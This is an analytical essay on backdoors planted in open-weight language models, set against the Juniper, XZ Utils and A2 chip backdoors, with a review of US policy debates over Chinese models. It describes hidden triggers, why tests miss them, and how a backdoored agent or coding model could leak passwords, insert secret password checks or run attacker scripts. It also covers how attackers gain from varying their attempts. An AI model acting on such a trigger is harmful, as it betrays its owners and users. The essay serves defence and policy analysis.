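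Booz Allen tried 27 descriptions of a customer and Hirundo tried five. Their results apply to those descriptions and perhaps to similar ones, but they don't show how the models would respond to an unrelated code word. Testers also can't try every possible trigger. A trigger made of six words from a vocabulary of 10,000 has 10²⁴ possible forms, and checking a billion of them every second would take about 30 million years. Scanners like Microsoft's can shorten the search, but a supplier can prepare for them. CNAS's *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks* (2026) points out that the difficulty of auditing AI software is a problem with the technology and not only with China.

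The lack of documented cases is therefore stronger evidence against backdoors with common triggers than against those with rare ones. People had downloaded Qwen3.8-Flash-Next more than three million times by late October 2026, so if a common phrase made it leak passwords, somebody would probably have noticed. A backdoor that responds only to one company's internal file names might never activate anywhere else, and no public test would include those names.

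## How steering a model differs from exploiting a hardware or software backdoor

Even if a language model's backdoor survives fine-tuning and escapes every test, it gives an attacker only what the model's output can achieve. In computer security, "backdoor" usually means a more powerful tool, a hidden way past a system's protections, such as a secret password or a deliberate weakness in its encryption. Two cases from widely used software and one from a laboratory chip show what attackers can do with such backdoors, how reliably the backdoors work and how victims can remove them.

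### A changed constant in Juniper's firewalls

In December 2015, the network equipment maker Juniper announced that it had found unauthorised code in ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen firewalls. Companies use these firewalls to run virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt traffic between offices. In *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018) reverse-engineered dozens of versions of ScreenOS to work out what had happened.

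Encryption needs random numbers that outsiders cannot predict. ScreenOS produced them with Dual EC, a method that the US National Security Agency had designed. It uses two public points on a curve, P and Q, which a computer can multiply by whole numbers. The device also keeps a secret number s, which changes at every step. The output comes from the point sQ, and the next secret number comes from the point sP. Suppose someone knows a number d for which P = dQ. They can multiply the point behind an output by d:

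$$d\,(sQ) = s\,(dQ) = sP$$

This gives them the next secret number and therefore every later output. There is no known practical way to calculate d from P and Q, but someone who chooses Q can pick it so that they know d.

In 2012, an intruder replaced Juniper's Q with a different one. ScreenOS sent 30 of the 32 bytes of an output unencrypted at the start of each connection, which left only 65,536 possibilities for the rest. Anyone who knew the new d could record a connection's traffic, work out its encryption keys and read its contents without contacting the device.

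Checkoway and colleagues bought a NetScreen device, installed their own Q and connected to the device using three different VPN set-ups. They decrypted each connection from its recorded traffic. The attack would fail in some other set-ups, such as an older protocol with a strong shared password that the attacker did not know.

Juniper shipped the altered software for more than three years. No test of the output could have revealed the change, because the numbers looked random to anyone without d. Juniper's first software update replaced the intruder's Q with its own, so anyone who knew the d that matched Juniper's Q could still have read the traffic. After press coverage, the company committed to removing Dual EC from its random-number generator. No update could protect traffic that the intruder had already recorded.

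### A malicious maintainer of XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a free set of compression tools that most Linux systems include. From late 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan contributed useful patches to the project and gradually gained control of it. According to the timeline in *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025), Jia Tan added a backdoor in February and March 2024, hidden in files that looked like test data. It targeted OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to servers remotely. OpenSSH does not use XZ directly, but several Linux distributions had modified it in a way that loaded XZ's code.

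*Wolves in the Repository* (2025) explains that whoever held the attacker's private key could log in with any password, or run commands before the server checked who they were. Securelist's *XZ backdoor*, an analysis by the security company Kaspersky, found that these commands could run with full administrator rights and that the backdoor could hide the login from the server's logs. Each command needed a valid signature specific to one server, so a researcher who recorded an attack could not replay it against another server.

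The xz backdoor was ordinary program code, so the same signed command should have worked every time on a suitable server. However, Freund (2024) reported in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that the malicious code installed itself only on one type of Linux system, and only when someone was building a package for certain distributions. The first version also caused crashes in some configurations, which the attacker tried to fix in the next release.

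Andres Freund, who describes himself as neither a security researcher nor a reverse engineer, found the backdoor after noticing that logins were using too much computing power. A failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. When he published his findings on 29 March 2024, the affected versions had mostly reached only pre-release Linux distributions. In a reply the same day, Gaynor (2024) asked whether people who built their own copies should go back to a release before 5.6.0, since only those releases were known to be unaffected. Going back removed the backdoor without anyone first having to understand how it worked.

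### One extra gate on a chip

Most companies that design chips pay an outside factory to make them. In *A2*, Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016) built a processor to show what a dishonest factory could add. Their addition can be as small as one gate, the basic building block of a digital circuit. It contains a capacitor, which stores electric charge. Each time a nearby wire switches on or off, the capacitor gains a little charge, which then slowly leaks away. Ordinary programs switch the wire too rarely to fill the capacitor, but an attacker's program can switch it rapidly. After about 7 to 14 rapid switches, the circuit changes the bit that records whether the current program has supervisor rights.

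An attacker who can already run an ordinary program on the machine can therefore take control of the whole machine. The attack worked on all ten chips the team tested, at six temperatures from −25°C to 100°C, and five standard test programs never triggered it.

Yang and colleagues expect the usual checks to miss the circuit. It occupies less than 0.08% of the chip's area and looks almost identical to the gates around it, even under an electron microscope. They estimate that it uses at most half a microwatt, thousands of times less than the processor. A test program that happened to trigger the circuit would probably not reveal it, since most software runs the same way with or without supervisor rights. The owner cannot remove the circuit with an update and has to replace the chip, but a new one from the same factory might contain the same circuit.

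### What weights can do by themselves

Software that the owner chooses uses a model's weights to calculate token probabilities, and a backdoor in the weights can change only these probabilities. The weights contain no instructions for opening a network connection or changing a password. The attacker can therefore steer what the model writes, but this causes harm only if a person relies on the output or a program acts on it. Backdoors in the template or computation graph that come with a model are closer to ordinary malicious software.

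Nathan Lambert made a version of this argument in May 2025, in *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models*, on his site Interconnects. He found that many Western companies refused to use Qwen and DeepSeek models even on their own computers, although weights alone cannot send anything back to their developers. Lambert wrote that he and other engineers found this refusal hard to accept. But he did not conclude that the companies were simply wrong, because they were mainly worried about what the models would write.

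| | Juniper | XZ Utils | A2 | Backdoor in weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gains | Can read encrypted traffic | Can run any command on a server | Supervisor rights for an ordinary program | A chosen kind of output |
| What the attacker has to do | Record traffic | Connect to the server | Run a program on the machine | Get the trigger into the model's input |
| Who can use it | Anyone who knows d | Anyone with the private key | Anyone who knows how to switch the wire | Usually anyone who knows the trigger |
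| How reliably it works | 3 of 3 test connections | Should work every time on suitable servers | 10 of 10 chips | From 0% to 100% after fine-tuning, depending on the backdoor |
| How the owner removes it | Software update | Earlier version | New chip | Different model, or retraining with uncertain results |

The trigger for a model backdoor has to be in text that the model processes, which limits when an attacker can use it. An attacker can type the trigger into a public chatbot or leave it on a web page that an agent will visit. But if a bank uses a model only to summarise its own internal reports, outsiders cannot insert the trigger. A supplier could choose a trigger that would appear in those reports anyway, such as the bank's name, but would then have no control over when the backdoor activated. The supplier would also learn nothing from it unless the model's output reached them.

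Most model backdoors also lack the protection that a private key gave the XZ attacker. If a successful attack leaves the trigger in a company's logs, the company can use the trigger to test its other models and train against the backdoor. A rival attacker who sees the trigger can use it too. A cryptographic trigger would prevent this, but researchers have mostly planted backdoors by training on examples, which does not provide that protection.

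### Repeated attempts

Repeated attempts can make up for a low success rate, as in the earlier example of a 7% backdoor. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each triggered attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. With ten attempts, the chance is about 18%, and the attacker would need 149 attempts to reach 95%.

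Whether the attempts are independent matters a great deal. Suppose the 2% is an average over 100 tasks, and the backdoor always works on 2 of them and never on the other 98. Repeating one randomly chosen task 50 times would then have only a 2% chance of success, because every attempt would have the same result. Trying 50 different tasks would have about a 75% chance of at least one success. An attacker facing an unfamiliar model should therefore vary the task, and so should a developer measuring a success rate.

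An attacker may get more or fewer than 50 attempts. Someone who wants a model to approve one particular loan application may get only one, while someone who puts a trigger in a popular code repository may get thousands with no further work, as different companies' agents read it. Each attempt also risks discovery. If an attempt has a 2% chance of succeeding and a separate 1% chance of alerting the owner, an attacker who keeps trying until one of these happens will succeed before alerting the owner about two times in three.

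Successfully triggering a model backdoor once is also usually worth less than logging in once through the XZ backdoor. Someone logged in as an administrator can explore the server and decide what to do next. A model backdoor produces the behaviour that the supplier chose before release, perhaps months earlier and without knowing where the model would end up. The supplier can make that behaviour more flexible, for example by having an agent download and run a script that the attacker can rewrite later, but this works only if the agent has the necessary access.

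### Control after release

The XZ attacker controlled the project, so when the backdoor caused crashes, they could release a corrected version as a normal update. The supplier of an open-weight model cannot update copies that people have already downloaded. If a developer's fine-tuning reduces a backdoor's success rate from 100% to 7%, the supplier cannot strengthen it again, change its trigger or give it a new target behaviour. They can only release another model and hope the developer adopts it.

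This also limits an honest supplier. If Alibaba discovered that an outsider had poisoned Qwen's training data, it could publish a clean model but could not repair the copies on other people's computers or the many models other developers had built from them. Juniper could offer every customer an update that replaced the faulty part and left the rest of the system unchanged.

### Inspection and removal

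The strongest objection to treating model backdoors as the lesser danger is that nobody can read weights the way they read code. Researchers who analyzed the XZ backdoor could list the commands it accepted and explain what each one did, but no method can produce such a list for a language model.

Readable code doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice a problem, though. ScreenOS appeared to pass Dual EC's output through a second random-number generator, which would have prevented the attack, but a programming error meant the second generator never ran. Several experienced researchers who suspected a mistake in that part of the code still missed it, and so did the accredited laboratory that certified the product.

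Comparing two versions of a program helps reveal a software backdoor. Soon after Juniper released its corrected software, outside researchers found that the only change behind the broken encryption was a few altered constants. *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether AI could make this kind of comparison, using compiled copies of XZ from before and after the attack. OpenAI's GPT-5 correctly classified the changes as malicious. The smaller GPT-5 mini classified them as harmless when it worked from its own summaries, but as malicious when it worked from GPT-5's summaries.

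A developer can easily compare two sets of weights and find every number that differs. But ordinary training may change billions of numbers, and no general method can predict from the differences what the model will do.

In this respect, a model is more like the A2 chip than like XZ. Normal use is unlikely to set off a rare trigger in either one, and inspecting the parts may not reveal the backdoor. Unlike a chip's owner, a model's owner can test a thousand copies at once, change any weight and change it back, or discard the model without buying new hardware.

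Removing malicious code from software gives a clearer result than retraining a model. Once a server runs a version of XZ without the malicious code, that backdoor is gone. A developer who retrains a model may lower the attack success rate to zero in tests and still not know whether the backdoor is gone or just inactive. Switching to an unrelated model certainly removes the backdoor, but the new model could have its own.

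The owner of a model can also isolate it, which is rarely possible for the systems in the other cases. A firewall has to handle network traffic, and OpenSSH has to accept connections. But a model that sorts documents can run on a computer with no internet connection, where even a perfectly reliable backdoor could not send anything out.

### Agents with tools

Many models now have access to tools, which weakens the claim that weights do nothing by themselves. The software around an agent finds commands in the model's output and runs them without human approval. If the agent can read passwords and make web requests, a single steered output can cause it to send those passwords to the attacker. If it can install programs with administrator rights, the attacker may gain as much control as the XZ backdoor offered.

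The effect of a model's backdoor still depends on what the owner allows the agent to do. The XZ code ran inside the program that checked logins, so it could skip the check and hide the evidence. An agent's command has to pass through the operating system's permissions and the company's network, either of which can block or record it. Suppose an agent repairs software on a machine that can contact only the company's own code server. Even if the backdoor made the agent try to send a password to an unknown address on every triggered input, the command would fail.

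Restrictions like these have gaps. The agent could write the password into a file that the company later publishes, using only the access it needs for its normal work. Many developers also give agents broad permissions because constant requests for approval slow them down. When an agent can run any command as an administrator and contact any server, steering it differs from exploiting a conventional backdoor mainly in being less reliable, and repeated attempts can make up for much of that.

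### Models that write software

A backdoored coding model can create a conventional backdoor by writing a security hole into a program. The hole works without the model, so deleting or retraining the model does not close it. Juniper's intruders, or perhaps someone else, also added a fixed password to ScreenOS that gave administrator access to anyone who knew it. If a model wrote a similar check for a secret password into a customer's program, the password would work every time, even if the model wrote such checks into only 2% of programs.

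According to Lambert, companies' concerns include security holes in generated code and models that run code on company systems. He thought it very likely that the models of May 2025 were safe, but wrote that their makers could not fully prove it without releasing the training data. In *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models*, a commentary on Lambert's essay, Willison (2025) agrees that the unreleased training data is the root of the problem. Lambert works on OLMo, an open model that competes with Qwen, and says openly that companies' distrust of Chinese models is an opportunity for such projects.

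Publishing the training data would help outsiders check a model for backdoors, but it would not be enough. They would need to confirm that the supplier had published all of the data and that the weights came from it. They would also need to find any poisoned documents, which might number a few hundred among billions.

People can inspect the programs that a model writes, even if they can't inspect the model. Suppose a backdoored model writes 1,000 programs for developers and puts a security hole in 20 of them. If the developers' reviews catch 90% of the holes, two flawed programs still go into use. The attacker then has to find those two, which may be easy if they are public websites but very hard if they run inside a company. Flawed code can also spread beyond the customer who asked for it. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* points out that code written for a startup may later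 reach a defence contractor.

The XZ case suggests that reviewers may do worse than 90% against a careful attacker. But a model has to write a convincing security hole for a program its supplier has never seen, whereas Jia Tan spent more than two years on a single project. In tests so far, some released coding models have written weaker code for some customers, but no backdoor has been confirmed.

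### The comparison with Huawei

American politicians often compare Chinese models to telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party made the fullest version of this argument in a joint report published on 20 November 2026. According to the report, a congressional committee warned about the two companies' equipment in 2012, but small American carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to "rip and replace" it.

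The committees argue that AI models could be an even harder problem. Unlike a radio installed on a tower, a model can pass from one product to another under new names. They say tracing all the models built from an original is "far harder than locating a piece of equipment", and that replacing them can take months.

The first part of this is convincing, because nobody has to register a download, and even a company that knows which model it uses may not know what that model came from. Cursor's customers learned that Composer 2 was based on Kimi only after outsiders noticed. DoorDash, one of three companies the committees studied, told them it had made significant use of 25 Chinese model families, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

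The evidence on replacement is more mixed. DoorDash said that replacing a model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch models for most other uses almost immediately. By contrast, Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, reports that the programme to remove Chinese telecommunications equipment was still unfinished after six years. Its approved costs had grown from $1.9 billion to nearly $5 billion. A company that changes models can usually keep its computers and doesn't have to send workers to cell towers.

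The committees also write that each adapted copy carries the original model's "training and behavior". This is only sometimes true of planted behaviours. In experiments, fine-tuning left some backdoors almost fully working and nearly eliminated others, so a developer should not assume either outcome.

Some of the report's examples concern a different danger. It describes attacks on South Korean banks in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool with a DeepSeek model, which did what the attacker wanted. Removing Chinese models from American companies would not have stopped that attacker, and the attacks don't show whether a model might secretly work against its owner. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), which announces the findings, lists the investigation's main subjects as the models' origins, their training, possible copying of American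 systems, and how companies acquire the models.

Sharma, a law professor, thinks the comparison with Huawei applies to the business around a model but not to the weights. The supplier can't cut off someone who has already downloaded the model, because they can keep it forever and run it without the supplier. But the supplier may also sell the cloud services, chips and staff training that customers need to use the model well, and customers will want the next version. She thinks a government that can switch to an American model within a few months isn't yet dependent, but this could change as its engineers and tools become tied to one family of models.

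She also notes that there is no publicly confirmed case of a state using a backdoor in Huawei equipment for espionage. She argues that China instead gained leverage from selling the equipment, because customers cannot easily switch suppliers. Model suppliers could gain the same leverage without ever planting a backdoor. But dependence would make a backdoor more useful, because a supplier whose customers adopt every new release has a new chance to plant one with each release, which makes up for its lack of control over old copies.

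### Testing or bans

*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the House committees' 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Others would set a standard for recording where models come from and require a list of the AI components in a product. Such a list would directly address the tracing problem, whatever country a model came from, and would let companies find affected products if someone discovered a backdoor.

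Critics say broader bans would be hard to enforce. Ryan Fedasiuk argues in *China's AI Is Spreading Fast* that people can download the models from dozens of places, and that a ban could cover thousands of adapted models from developers with no connection to Chinese intelligence. He prefers minimum security standards for models on American cloud services. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, whose author used to lead AI diplomacy at the State Department, also calls for testing first. It supports restricting particular suppliers or uses only after published results justify doing so, because a ban without evidence would look arbitrary to businesses and allies.

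Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* goes further and proposes the same tests for every capable model, American or Chinese. A model would have to pass them to enter the US market and could lose that access if later tests revealed a flaw. This would cover American models in which an outsider has planted a backdoor, which a ban on Chinese models would miss. But the proposed tests are for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control, and a model with a hidden trigger could pass all three.

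*Test, Standardize, Restrict* lists backdoors among the properties that testers can measure. That is true when the testers know the trigger or can recover it. When the trigger is unknown, a test can sometimes prove that a backdoor exists but cannot prove that there is none.

Fedasiuk writes that no certification can guarantee that even a medium-sized model has no backdoor, and that standards should aim to deter casual attackers and make someone legally responsible when a serious attack succeeds. He says no current regulations make anyone liable for poisoning a model or distributing a poisoned one.
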